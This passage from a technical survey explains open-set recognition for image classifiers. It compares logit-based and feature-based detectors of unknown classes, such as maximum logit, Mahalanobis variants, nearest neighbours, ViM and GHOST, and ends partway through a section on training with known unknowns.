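Until 2021, most papers on open-set recognition compared a new method with the maximum softmax probability and reported a large improvement. This baseline's usual AUROC on TinyImageNet, the hardest of the small benchmarks, was 57.7%. Vaze and colleagues traced that number to a 2018 study whose public code trained every model for only 30 passes through the data. They trained the same kind of network for longer, then added standard image classification techniques one by one.

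| Training and score | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes, maximum softmax | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| 100 passes, maximum logit | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random changes to the training images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual start to the learning rate | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
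| Five networks averaged | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Every row from the second on uses the maximum logit. The single network's result, reported for comparison with earlier work, is 83.0%, which is 25.3 points above the old baseline. Nearly all of that gain came from training, since the softmax score on the fully trained network reached 82.7%. The choice of score mattered more on the CIFAR-10 split, where better training raised the softmax result from 67.7% to 90.1% and the maximum logit added another 3.5 points.

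This simple method beat the best published results on four of the six small benchmarks. Some of those results came from elaborate systems such as ARPL+CS, which learns a point in feature space for each class to represent everything outside that class, and generates confusing images to train on. When Vaze and colleagues applied the improved training to ARPL+CS too, its TinyImageNet result rose from 78.2% to 82.5%, and its average over the six benchmarks came within 0.03 points of the maximum logit's. OpenHybrid's published result on CIFAR-10 was still higher than the maximum logit's, at 95.0% against 93.6%, though Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce OpenHybrid's results with their shorter training.

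Many earlier papers had not reported accuracy on the known classes, so readers could not tell whether a new method detected unknowns better or merely used a better classifier. Since then, a convincing comparison has needed a baseline trained equally well.

Vaze and colleagues compared the maximum logit with ARPL, a version without the generated images, on the harder Semantic Shift Benchmark using ResNet-50. Each cell gives the AUROC on easy unseen classes, then on hard ones.

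| Test | Maximum logit | ARPL |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3% / 79.3% | 83.5% / 75.5% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% / 82.3% | 87.0% / 77.7% |
| ImageNet | 78.7% / 72.8% | 79.3% / 74.0% |

On cars, ARPL was slightly ahead, by 0.6 and 1.2 points in the area under the OSCR curve. Neither method does well on ImageNet's hard classes, where the maximum logit ranks the unknown image above the known one in 27% of pairs. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that many of these test images contain known objects, which probably makes the ImageNet figures worse than they should be.

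### Does a better classifier make a better detector?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones. They trained three methods on the small benchmarks and plotted accuracy on the known classes against AUROC. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean that every point lay on a rising straight line.

That plot pools datasets of very different difficulty. Classifying handwritten digits and rejecting unfamiliar ones are both easy, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. These differences would produce some correlation even if better training did not improve detection. The other comparisons avoid this problem by keeping the known classes fixed. Across the TinyImageNet training variants in the table above, the correlation was 0.93. Across networks of several designs trained on ImageNet, it was 0.63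 for the easy unseen classes and 0.88 for the hard ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was 1.00 and 0.99, respectively.

They justify the link through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the images it labels with 70% confidence, it labels 70% correctly. In symbols, with f(x) for the confidence and ŷ for the predicted class:

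P(ŷ = y | f(x) = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A classifier that minimises the cross-entropy loss on unlimited data is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its probability of being correct. Vaze and colleagues reason that a more accurate classifier is probably closer to that minimum and so better calibrated. Low confidence should then be a better warning of error, including on objects from new classes, since any label the classifier gives them is wrong.

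The last step of the argument fails because calibration covers only images from the known classes. Suppose a road classifier labels 1,000 images of cars, trucks and pedestrians with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, so it is calibrated at that level. It could label images of deer as pedestrians with 50% or 99% confidence, and its calibration on the known classes would be the same. Unlimited training data would not help, since the extra images would also be of cars, trucks and pedestrians.

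The TinyImageNet results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. The largest gain from a single late step, 4.6 points of AUROC alongside 1.7 points of accuracy, came from label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct class and spreads the difference across all classes. Vaze and colleagues set the smoothing to 0.9. Under the usual formula, with 20 classes, this makes the target 14.5% for the correct class and 4.5% for each of the others. A network that met those targets would be badly calibrated, because it would be right far more often than its confidence implied. Yet this training produced their best single network on that dataset.

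Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, discuss a simpler explanation from earlier work: detectors may mostly separate correctly classified known images from everything else. AUROC is an average over known images, so it splits exactly into two parts:

AUROC = accuracy × AUROC for correctly classified images + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC for misclassified images

Suppose correctly classified images outscore unknowns 85% of the time and misclassified ones 50% of the time. Raising accuracy from 64% to 84% then lifts AUROC from 72.4% to 79.4%, although the scores of the unknowns have not changed. The improvement is still useful, because with fewer low-scoring known images the system can use a stricter threshold. But the gain is limited, since in this example even 100% accuracy would raise AUROC only to 85%.

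### Later tests of the correlation

Evidence from more accurate networks fits that limit. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) reports rank correlations between accuracy and AUROC of 0.6 to 0.73 at most levels of difficulty. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, the correlations were only 0.34 to 0.43. For those models, AUROC correlated more strongly (0.54 to 0.77) with how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones on known classes. Vaze and colleagues had noticed that their trend was less clear at very high accuracy, but could not tell whether the link was weakening or the AUROCs were too close to their maximum to rise much further.

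Wang and colleagues found that OOD detection improved with accuracy on small datasets but worsened with accuracy on large ones. The evidence for a general reversal is thin, because the large-scale plot compares only four kinds of training, two of which use extra outlier images. Their experiment with Mixup is easier to interpret. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions, such as 70% truck and 30% car. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the maximum logit's average AUROC on unknowns from six other datasets fell from 94.4% to 86.6%, and the energy score's fell by 11 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing confidence between two classes lowers the largest activations, which weakens the magnitude signal. However, the maximum logit's average barely changed on the small held-out-class tests (90.3% to 90.7%),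 so Mixup did not worsen detection of every kind of unknown.

Krumpl and colleagues ran the most controlled test, keeping the network design (ResNet-50) and the training data (ImageNet) fixed. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 networks that differed only in their training method, using eight sets of unknowns. Detection improved with accuracy among networks up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Many of these networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images and lowers accuracy. The correlation was −0.08 among networks above 76.19% and 0.04 across all 56.

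A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so more accurate training does not reliably harm detection, but accuracy no longer predicts how well unknowns are detected. The pattern appeared for both near and far unknowns, though its strength varied with the detector. Detection by maximum softmax probability improved a lot as accuracy rose towards the baseline, while SCALE and ReAct, two detectors that modify the features, worsened the most as accuracy rose beyond it. Mixup, the related method CutMix and a newer standard training recipe all narrowed the range of maximum logits, which made the scores of known and unknown images more similar.

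These findings are compatible with the near-perfect correlation reported among ResNets in 2021. Those networks differed in size, and a larger network may learn richer features that help with both classification and detecting unknowns. Krumpl and colleagues held size constant and varied the training, and some training techniques raise accuracy but make known and unknown classes harder to separate by their scores. Anyone who switches to a more accurate network therefore has to measure detection again.

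### Ambiguous images and confident mistakes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on output scores treat uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to as evidence that it belongs to a new one. As a result, they can reject an image of a known class because it is hard to label, and accept an image of an unknown class because the classifier confidently mislabels it.

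If a car and a pedestrian are equally prominent in a street photograph, with logits of 8 for each and 2 for "truck", the softmax score is just under 50%. This is lower than the deer's 66.5%, although both objects are known. Many ImageNet photographs also contain several known objects but have only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and showed that networks were much less certain about them than about other known ones. Logit-based scores separated them from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. This subset was deliberately difficult, and the scores did better on ImageNet as a whole, but a street camera will often have several known objects in view.

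The opposite error occurs when the classifier confidently assigns an unknown to a known class. A network that has learned to tell trucks from cars may label a dog "truck" if the dog matches the features that separate the two. Li and colleagues found this with the "striped" pictures in Textures, where all the logit-based scores they tried performed about as well as guessing. The networks' confidence was as high on the striped pictures as on images of known classes. However, some of the striped pictures show zebras, a known class that a detector should accept, so the example is weaker than it looks.

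The two errors make each other worse when a system uses a single threshold. Suppose 8% of known images are ambiguous and score below all the clear ones. To accept 95% of known images, the system must set its threshold low enough to include some of the ambiguous ones, and it then accepts every unknown that scores above that threshold. Across 14 networks trained or tested with ImageNet-1K as the known classes, Li and colleagues measured an average FPR@95 of over 60% for scores of this type, including all three defined above. This means that, on average, the networks accepted over 60% of unknowns as known when the threshold accepted 95% of known images.

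Better uncertainty estimates do not necessarily fix the problem. One popular approach keeps a range of plausible network weights instead of a single set and treats disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. A simple version is to average several networks, which added a point of AUROC on TinyImageNet. But the disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so it shrinks as examples of the known classes are added. Li and colleagues tested this by fitting a range of weights for the final layer of a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the level of a classifier with a single set of weights.

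## Rejecting unknowns by the classifier's internal features

Logits discard some of the information in the features. A ResNet-18 with three known classes turns 512 features into 3 logits, so the features can change in at least 509 independent directions without changing any logit. If a deer's features differ from a pedestrian's only in those directions, the two have the same logits, and no score computed from logits can reject the deer without also rejecting the pedestrian. With 1,000 known classes, every direction may change at least one logit, but some directions may still barely affect them.

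Feature-based detectors score an image directly from its features. To build one, an engineer runs the training images through the trained network and records where the features of the known classes fall. The detector then scores a new image by how well its features fit that record. The record can be one average per class, an ellipse around that average, a set of boxes, or the features of every training image.

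### Distance from the class average

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2015, was the first method to give a trained network a probability for "unknown". It uses the whole vector of logits instead of the features, but later feature-based detectors adopted its approach. OpenMax relies on the pattern the logits form. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish as well as the one for hammerheads, while the logit for "baseball" stays low. An unknown object may produce a high hammerhead logit without the rest of the pattern.

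Fitting takes three steps for each known class:

1. Average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances.

The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It gives a probability W(d) that is close to 0 when the distance d is typical for the class and close to 1 when d exceeds almost every distance seen in training.

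For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by their logits and removes part of each leading logit:

share removed from the class in place i = W(d) × (α − i) / α

Here α is the number of classes to revise, which Bendale and Boult set to 10 out of 1,000. The amounts removed add up to a new logit for "unknown", and softmax then runs over all the classes plus that one. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 − W(d) in place of W(d), which would penalise images for lying close to the average. The version here follows the paper's text.)

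Take the deer from the road example, revise all three classes, and suppose that W(d) is 0.9 for each of them.

| | Car | Truck | Pedestrian | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Share removed | 30% | 0% | 60% | |
| Revised logit | 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Probability | 19.2% | 12.9% | 15.7% | 52.2% |

OpenMax rejects the deer because "unknown" has the highest probability. It also rejects any image whose highest probability falls below a threshold. Bendale and Boult kept this second rule because an unfamiliar kind of shark can produce a pattern that resembles the hammerhead average but is weaker. They acknowledge that OpenMax will probably accept unknowns that are fine-grained variants of a known class.

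Because the "unknown" probability rises with distance, a threshold on it limits open space risk, at least in the space of logits. The fit is the weak point because only twenty images out of roughly 1,300 determine each class's curve, and one mislabelled image among them can dominate it, as Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *GHOST*. Bendale and Boult found that fitting more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more unknowns but also too many known images. They recommend choosing such settings with a sample of unknowns, so using OpenMax requires some guess about which unknowns will appear.

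### Allowing for the shape of a class

Euclidean distance weights every direction equally, although a class's features may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing each squared offset by the variance in its direction.

Suppose a network has only two features, and that the images of trucks have mean (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The first might follow the length of the vehicle, which differs greatly between trucks, and the second the shape of the wheels, which does not. For a point (x, y):

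squared Mahalanobis distance = x² / 4 + y² / 0.25

If the truck features follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to two dimensions), a threshold of 5.99 on this quantity accepts 95% of trucks. With ordinary distance, the region that accepts the same share is a circle with a radius of about 4.

| Point | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Ordinary threshold | Mahalanobis threshold |
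|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | accept | accept |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 9 | accept | reject |
| (4.5, 0) | 4.5 | 5.06 | reject | accept |

Only the Mahalanobis threshold correctly rejects the point (0, 1.5), which is half as far from the mean as (3, 0) but represents wheels that no ordinary truck has. The same threshold can also miss an unseen class, as the point (4.5, 0) shows. Suppose trams are unseen, and the network represents their wheels much like a truck's, but their bodies are longer than almost any truck's. Their features lie along the wide direction, where the threshold allows large offsets, so the detector accepts trams that a plain circle would have rejected.

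With hundreds of features and many classes, the calculation has the same form. Write f for the feature vector of the new image and μₖ for the mean feature vector of class k. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how the features vary together. Then:

squared distance to class k = (f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

detection score = −(the smallest of these distances over all classes)

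Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rotate the axes to the directions in which the features vary independently. The formula then becomes a sum of squared offsets, each divided by the variance in its direction, as in the truck example.

The standard version uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so every class gets an ellipse of the same shape and size around its own mean. Separate matrices would describe the classes better but need far more data. For example, if a class has 1,000 training images and the network has 1,024 features, the class's covariance matrix has no inverse and the distance cannot be computed. Sharing the matrix avoids this problem but fits poorly when some classes vary more than others. If trucks vary much more than pedestrians, the shared ellipse is too tight for trucks and too loose for pedestrians,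 so a deer near the pedestrian mean is more likely to be accepted as a pedestrian.

### Subtracting what all images have in common

Ren and colleagues examined why the distance often misses near unknowns. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unseen classes. In the 120 directions where the known features varied most, the unknowns lay clearly farther from the class means than known images did. In the remaining directions the two groups looked the same. The score adds up the contributions from all directions, and those from the uninformative ones were large enough to obscure the difference.

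Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training images together, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the distance to it:

relative distance to class k = distance to class k − distance to the overall Gaussian

Suppose a new image is 3 units from a class mean in each of two directions, and the variance within the class is 1 in both. Each direction adds 9 to the ordinary squared distance. The method then subtracts the squared distance from the overall mean, divided by the overall variance. In the first direction the classes differ, so the overall variance is larger, say 10. If the image is 5 units from the overall mean, that direction contributes 9 − 25/10 = 6.5. In the second direction all classes share the same mean and variance, so the contribution is 9 − 9 = 0. The subtraction has removed the direction that carries no information about class. On CIFAR-100,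 subtracting in this way raised AUROC from 75% to 81%.

The relative score can discard useful information. The overall covariance matrix equals the shared within-class matrix plus a term that depends only on the class means, and K means can differ from one another in at most K − 1 directions. In all other directions, the two distances cancel. With three road classes and 512 features, the relative score therefore depends on just two combinations of the features, and a deer that stands out in any other way is not scored as more unusual. With 100 classes, the limit rises to 99 combinations. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance did slightly better than the relative one, at 94.4% against 93.1%. They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions.

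### Removing the length of the feature vector

The Mahalanobis distance detects unseen classes well on some networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces much of this difference to the length of the feature vectors.

If a class's features followed a Gaussian distribution in high dimensions, its feature vectors would have almost equal lengths. For example, 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1 nearly always give a length between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein compared this kind of prediction with the training features of SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, and found that the real lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. The detector scored images with short feature vectors as known whether or not they were, and many unknowns had short vectors. Detection improved when they artificially lengthened the unknowns'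 vectors and worsened when they shortened them. This problem also explains why the detector sometimes accepts a plain black square, because images with little variation in colour produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors.

The opposite happens with the maximum logit, where a short feature vector leads to a low score and rejection. Switching from one detector to the other on such a network changes which unknowns are wrongly accepted.

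Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its own length before doing anything else:

f′ = f / ‖f‖

The class means, the covariance matrix and the new image's distance are all computed from f′, so only the direction of the feature vector affects the result. The scaled features fit the method's assumptions better. Müller and Hein measured how far the variances of individual classes departed from the shared ones, and scaling reduced this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B. It also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the rejected known images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. Scaling lowered the average FPR@95 on 41 of 44 ImageNet networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose training had already given them feature vectors of consistent length.

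Scaling discards the length of the feature vector. If a deer's vector points in the same direction as a typical pedestrian's but is half as long, Mahalanobis++ cannot separate them, while the maximum logit might. How much this matters depends on whether length is informative, and the evidence conflicts. Vaze and colleagues, using small datasets, found shorter vectors for new classes. Cruz and colleagues found the opposite in large networks trained on ImageNet. They compared 20 images of one class with unknowns that a large transformer had mistaken for that class. The vectors of the known images had an average length of 3.48, while those of the unknowns from five different test sets averaged between 5.26 and 5.92. The unknowns strongly activated features that were barely active for the real class.

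Their own detector, PostMax, turns this into a score by dividing the highest logit by the length of the feature vector, then converting the result to a probability with a distribution fitted to correctly classified training images. The division would raise the scores of unknowns on a network where they have shorter vectors, so engineers have to check which pattern their network follows.

### Comparing with stored training images

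A Gaussian peaks at the class mean, but a class may have no images there. Suppose the trucks in the two-feature example fall into two tight groups, with side views near (−2, 0) and front views near (2, 0). Their mean is (0, 0) and the variance in the first feature is about 4, as before. An unknown at (0, 0) then gets the best possible Mahalanobis score, although the nearest truck is about 2 units away.

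The k-nearest-neighbour detector avoids this because it makes no assumption about shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes it as follows:

1. Scale the feature vector of every training image to length 1 and store it.
2. Scale the feature vector of the new image in the same way.
3. Compute its distance to every stored vector and sort the distances.
4. Use the k-th smallest distance, with a minus sign, as the detection score.

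detection score = −‖f′ − (the k-th nearest stored vector)‖

An unknown between the two groups of trucks now gets a poor score, if the gap remains after scaling. The choice of k is a compromise. With k = 1, a single mislabelled training image is enough to make similar unknowns look known. If a picture of a tram is labelled "truck", other trams will have a close neighbour. A larger k protects against this but gives worse scores to rare kinds of known object, such as a crane truck with only a few training examples.

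This score does not use class labels, so an image halfway between the trucks and the cars gets a good score if it has enough neighbours of either class.

### The part of the features that known images do not use

The features of known images usually vary strongly in some directions and very little in the rest. ViM, a 2022 detector, uses this together with the logits. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, summarise it as combining the logits with the residual, the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main subspace of the training features. The method has four steps:

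1. Find the directions that account for most of the variation in the training features. Together they form the main subspace.
2. Split the new image's feature vector into a part inside that subspace and a part at right angles to it. The length of the second part is the residual, r.
3. Multiply r by a constant c, chosen so that c × r on the training images has the same average as their highest logit.
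4. Treat c × r as the logit of an extra class, "unknown", and include it in the softmax.

The probability of "unknown" ranks images in the same order as a simple difference, which gives the detection score:

detection score = energy score − c × r

Suppose c × r is 4 for both the deer and the half-hidden pedestrian. The deer has an energy score of 3.41, so its detection score is −0.59 and its probability of being unknown is 64.4%. The pedestrian has an energy score of 8.41, so the detection score is 4.41 and the probability of being unknown is 1.2%. These results differ only because the logits differ. The mattress with three logits of 6 has an energy score of 7.10, close to the pedestrian's. If its features contain a large component that no known image has, and c × r is 9, its detection score drops to −1.90 and the detector rejects it.

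In the two-feature example, the main subspace is the wide direction and the residual is the offset in the narrow one. The residual is 1.5 for the point (0, 1.5) and zero for the tram at (4.5, 0). It therefore does not detect the tram, for much the same reason that Mahalanobis distance does not, and ViM can reject the tram only through the logits.

### One Gaussian per class

GHOST gives each class its own shape, which the shared covariance matrix does not allow. To keep the number of stored values small, Rabinowitz and colleagues ignore how features vary together. For each class they take the training images that the network classified correctly and store the mean and standard deviation of each feature. For a new image, the network first predicts a class. GHOST then measures how many standard deviations each feature lies from that class's mean and adds up the results:

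s = sum over all features of |feature − class mean| / class standard deviation

detection score = highest logit / s

In the truck example, the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) has s = 3/2 = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) has s = 1.5/0.5 = 3. If both have a highest logit of 6, their detection scores are 6/1.5 = 4 and 6/3 = 2. An unknown can score low because its highest logit is small or because its features don't fit the class the network chose.

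Using a separate standard deviation for each class should treat varied classes more fairly. A network may represent pedestrians consistently and trucks loosely, and a detector that assumes the same spread for both will wrongly reject more trucks. Rabinowitz and colleagues made this fairness a main aim. Averages are also less sensitive to a few mislabelled images than OpenMax's fit, which uses the most distant images in each class.

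GHOST does not account for relationships between features. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (2, 2) is then a fairly ordinary member of the class, while (2, −2) is extremely unusual. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80, but GHOST computes s = 4 for both.

The Gaussian assumption has only loose support. Rabinowitz and colleagues took it from theorems about the weights of very wide networks and extended it to the features by analogy. They say a proof for every modern network is unlikely and recommend testing the assumption on each network.

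### Changing the activations before scoring

ReAct, ASH and SCALE modify the features of the new image, pass the modified features through the ordinary classification layer, and usually compute the energy score from the resulting logits.

- ReAct limits large activations. With a cap of 2, the features 0.5, 1 and 6 become 0.5, 1 and 2.
- ASH sets the smallest activations to zero and, in its most common version, scales up the ones that remain.
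- SCALE removes nothing. It multiplies all the activations by a factor that depends on how much of the total comes from the largest ones.

All three rely on known and unknown images having different distributions of activations. ReAct suits unknowns whose high logit comes from a few extreme features, because the cap lowers that logit a lot but changes a typical known image little. A particular network may not behave this way. If an unseen class has activations distributed like those of a known class, the adjustment affects both similarly.

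ASH was designed for convolutional networks and treats the smallest activations as the least important. Features in these networks are usually zero or positive, so a small activation means that a pattern is absent. Transformer features can be strongly negative, and the smallest values are then not the least important. This is probably part of why ASH's AUROC on two transformers was only 45% to 53% in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026).

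### Monitors that remember activation patterns

Researchers in software verification instead wanted a monitor that runs beside the network and raises an alarm when the network enters a state it never entered in training.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2019) describes a monitor that records only whether each monitored unit is on or off. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so a unit counts as on if its activation is positive and off if it is zero. For each class, the monitor stores the on/off patterns produced by correctly classified training images. When the network labels a new image "pedestrian", the monitor checks whether the image's pattern matches one stored for pedestrians or differs from one in only a few units. This tolerance is necessary because 512 units have 2⁵¹² possible patterns, and almost every new image of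 a real pedestrian would produce one that the monitor had not stored.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2020) also kept the size of the activations. According to Yahiaoui and colleagues, the monitor divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of each feature in each cluster. These ranges define a box for each cluster. The monitor accepts a new image if its features fall inside any box of the predicted class, and otherwise raises an alarm.

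Boxes are easy to inspect because an engineer can see which feature is out of range, but their corners contain a lot of empty space. Suppose the trucks in the two-feature example range from −4 to 4 in the first feature and from −1 to 1 in the second. The point (3.9, 0.9) is inside the box, even though there may be no truck with both such a long body and such unusual wheels. An ellipse that just fits inside a two-dimensional box fills 79% of it. In ten dimensions, the corresponding ellipsoid fills only 0.25%, so nearly all of the box is corners. Dividing a class into many small clusters reduces this empty space.

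The 2026 bounding-box score from Yahiaoui and colleagues replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. It has two versions. One counts how many monitored values fall outside their range, and the other adds up how far outside they fall. Either way, the score for a class comes from whichever of its boxes fits best. Yahiaoui and colleagues then average over the classes, using the network's own probabilities as weights:

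anomaly score = sum over classes of (probability of class × violations for that class)

Suppose the deer violates 12 ranges in its best-fitting pedestrian box, 40 in its best car box and 50 in its best truck box. With the probabilities from the road example, the anomaly score is 0.665 × 12 + 0.245 × 40 + 0.090 × 50 = 22.3. The pedestrian boxes alone would give 12. Averaging therefore raises the score of images that fit the boxes of every class badly and for which the network spreads its probability across classes. It helped most on ImageNet, which has many similar classes.

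They also monitor convolutional layers, whose output is a grid of activations for each learned pattern. For each pattern, they store the lowest activation, the highest activation, and the share of positions where the pattern is active. Recording the activation at every position would make the monitor react when an object merely moves across the picture.

### What each detector needs

The table compares the detectors for a network with 1,000 known classes, 1.3 million training images and 512 features. The storage figures use four bytes per number and include only what the detector adds to the network. The settings exclude the acceptance threshold, which every detector needs.

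| Detector | Main assumption about known images | Storage | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | Each class surrounds one average, and its largest distances follow a Weibull curve | 4 MB | Tail size, number of classes revised, type of distance |
| Mahalanobis and Mahalanobis++ | All classes have the same Gaussian shape | 3 MB | None |
| Relative Mahalanobis | As above, and one Gaussian describes all images together | 4 MB | None |
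| Nearest neighbours | A known image has close neighbours in the training set | 2.7 GB | k |
| ViM | Features stay close to one flat subspace | Up to 1 MB | Size of the subspace |
| GHOST | Each class is Gaussian, with features that vary independently | 4 MB | None |
| ReAct, ASH, SCALE | Large and small activations differ from those of unknowns | Almost none | Cap, or share of activations treated as small |
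| Bounding-box score | Each cluster of a class fills a box | About 150 MB | Layers, clusters, type of violation |

The figure for the bounding-box score assumes 36 clusters per class, following Yahiaoui and colleagues' rule of using the square root of the number of images. The figure covers only the last layer of features, and each extra layer increases it.

Computing time follows a similar pattern. A ResNet-18 performs roughly 1.8 billion multiplications to classify one standard-sized image. An exhaustive nearest-neighbour search adds about 670 million, while Mahalanobis distance adds under a million if the engineer prepares the matrix in advance. GHOST needs only one subtraction and one division per feature. Search indexes and smaller reference sets make nearest-neighbour search much faster, but engineers have to rebuild or maintain the index whenever the training set changes. A box is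 simpler to update, since adding new images only means widening its ranges.

Most of these detectors use the last layer of features, but the original Mahalanobis detector of 2018 computed a distance at each of several layers and took a weighted sum. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) explains that finding the best weights requires examples of unknowns, which may bias the detector towards unknowns of that kind, so it leaves the combination out of its experiments.

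Yahiaoui and colleagues tested how the choice of layers affects detection. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, adding three or four earlier layers to the last one raised AUROC from 83% to 90% on far unknowns but lowered it from 80% to between 76% and 77% on near unknowns. Early layers respond to low-level texture, which helps separate far unknowns from the known classes, but for near unknowns these layers mostly add noise. Detecting a far unknown such as a dirty lens may therefore require different layers from detecting a near one such as a deer, and a detector tuned on far unknowns can be worse at finding near ones.

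A detector with no settings is easier to test fairly because nobody can tune it on the test unknowns. Its results still depend on choices that its formula does not show. All of Müller and Hein's improvement comes from one division, and GHOST's results depend on whether the network's features are roughly Gaussian.

More flexible descriptions of the known classes can capture gaps and curves that a single ellipse misses, as with the two groups of trucks, but they have not reliably performed better. Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a normalising flow, a neural network that can learn distributions of almost any shape. This raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 74.9% to 76.1% without the subtraction, but lowered it from 81.0% to 78.3% with the subtraction. Müller and Hein report that nobody has yet made mixtures of several Gaussians work as a post-hoc detector at the scale of ImageNet. The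 amount of data also matters. With the bounding-box score, using more clusters per class improved detection on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, but slightly worsened it for near unknowns on CIFAR-100, which has 500.

In Müller and Hein's comparison, nearest neighbours had a higher average FPR@95 than Mahalanobis++ on all 44 ImageNet networks, even though both methods scale the features to length 1. This is probably because the 1,300 images per class are spread thinly over hundreds of dimensions, so even an image of a known class, such as a truck, may have no close neighbour. The shared covariance matrix in Mahalanobis++ describes the features more crudely, but it is estimated from all 1.3 million training images.

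## Giving the detector examples or names of other classes

Logit-based and feature-based detectors normally learn from images of the known classes alone. But the builders of a road system usually have some idea of what other objects might appear. They can train the detector on photographs of deer and mattresses, or give the words "deer" and "mattress" to a model that compares images with text.

### Three ways to train on known unknowns

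The three main ways to use known unknowns all keep the cross-entropy loss for images of known classes. They differ in the output they train the classifier to give for a known unknown.

**Outlier exposure** requires equal probabilities for all K known classes:

loss = cross-entropy on known images + λ × average penalty on known unknowns

penalty for one image = −(log p₁ + … + log p_K) / K

The usual λ for images is 0.5. With three road classes, the penalty is lowest, at 1.10, when the classifier gives each class 33.3%. The deer's percentages of 24.5%, 9.0% and 66.5% give a penalty of 1.41. The entropic open-set loss, from 2018, differs only in how it weights the known unknowns.

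If the added constants are zero, halving the deer's features changes its logits from 2, 1 and 3 to 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and the penalty falls to 1.18. The network doesn't have to produce short feature vectors to minimize the penalty, since three equal logits of 6 would also reach the minimum. But shortening a vector never raises the penalty, whatever its direction, and training tends to shorten the vectors.

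**Objectosphere** starts from the entropic open-set loss and acts on the length of the feature vector f directly. It adds a small constant times one of these terms:

- for a known image: max(0, ξ − ‖f‖²)
- for a known unknown: ‖f‖²

With ξ = 10, a known image whose squared length is 4 adds 6 to the loss, and one whose squared length is 12 adds nothing. A known unknown adds its whole squared length, so training pushes that length towards zero.

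**An extra class** is the oldest of the three methods and dates back to at least 1990. The network learns an additional output, "unknown", from the known unknowns with ordinary cross-entropy. If the deer's logit for "unknown" is 5, the probability of "pedestrian" falls from 66.5% to 11.2%, because "unknown" has a probability of 83.1%. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh and colleagues use only the highest probability among the known classes as the detection score. A large "unknown" probability still lowers this score, because the probabilities sum to 1.

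### New pictures of old classes

The ImageNet protocols P1 to P3 test whether a network trained to reject some classes, such as deer, also rejects classes it has never seen, such as a fallen ladder. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on all three protocols, using known classes only, an extra class or the entropic open-set loss, and combined each network with five scoring methods.

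Most combinations worked well on new images of the classes used as known unknowns, but tended to do poorly on classes absent from training, especially in the harder conditions. Training on known unknowns still helped, since the entropic open-set loss improved almost all of the scoring methods. But if a team trains its road system with deer as a known unknown, testing it on more deer pictures gives very little evidence of how well it will detect ladders, which it never saw in training.

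### How shrinking one class shrinks another

Outlier exposure and Objectosphere can also damage the known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues call the problem magnitude collapse. Suppose the known unknowns include shop mannequins, which look like pedestrians:

1. Training shortens the feature vectors of the mannequins.
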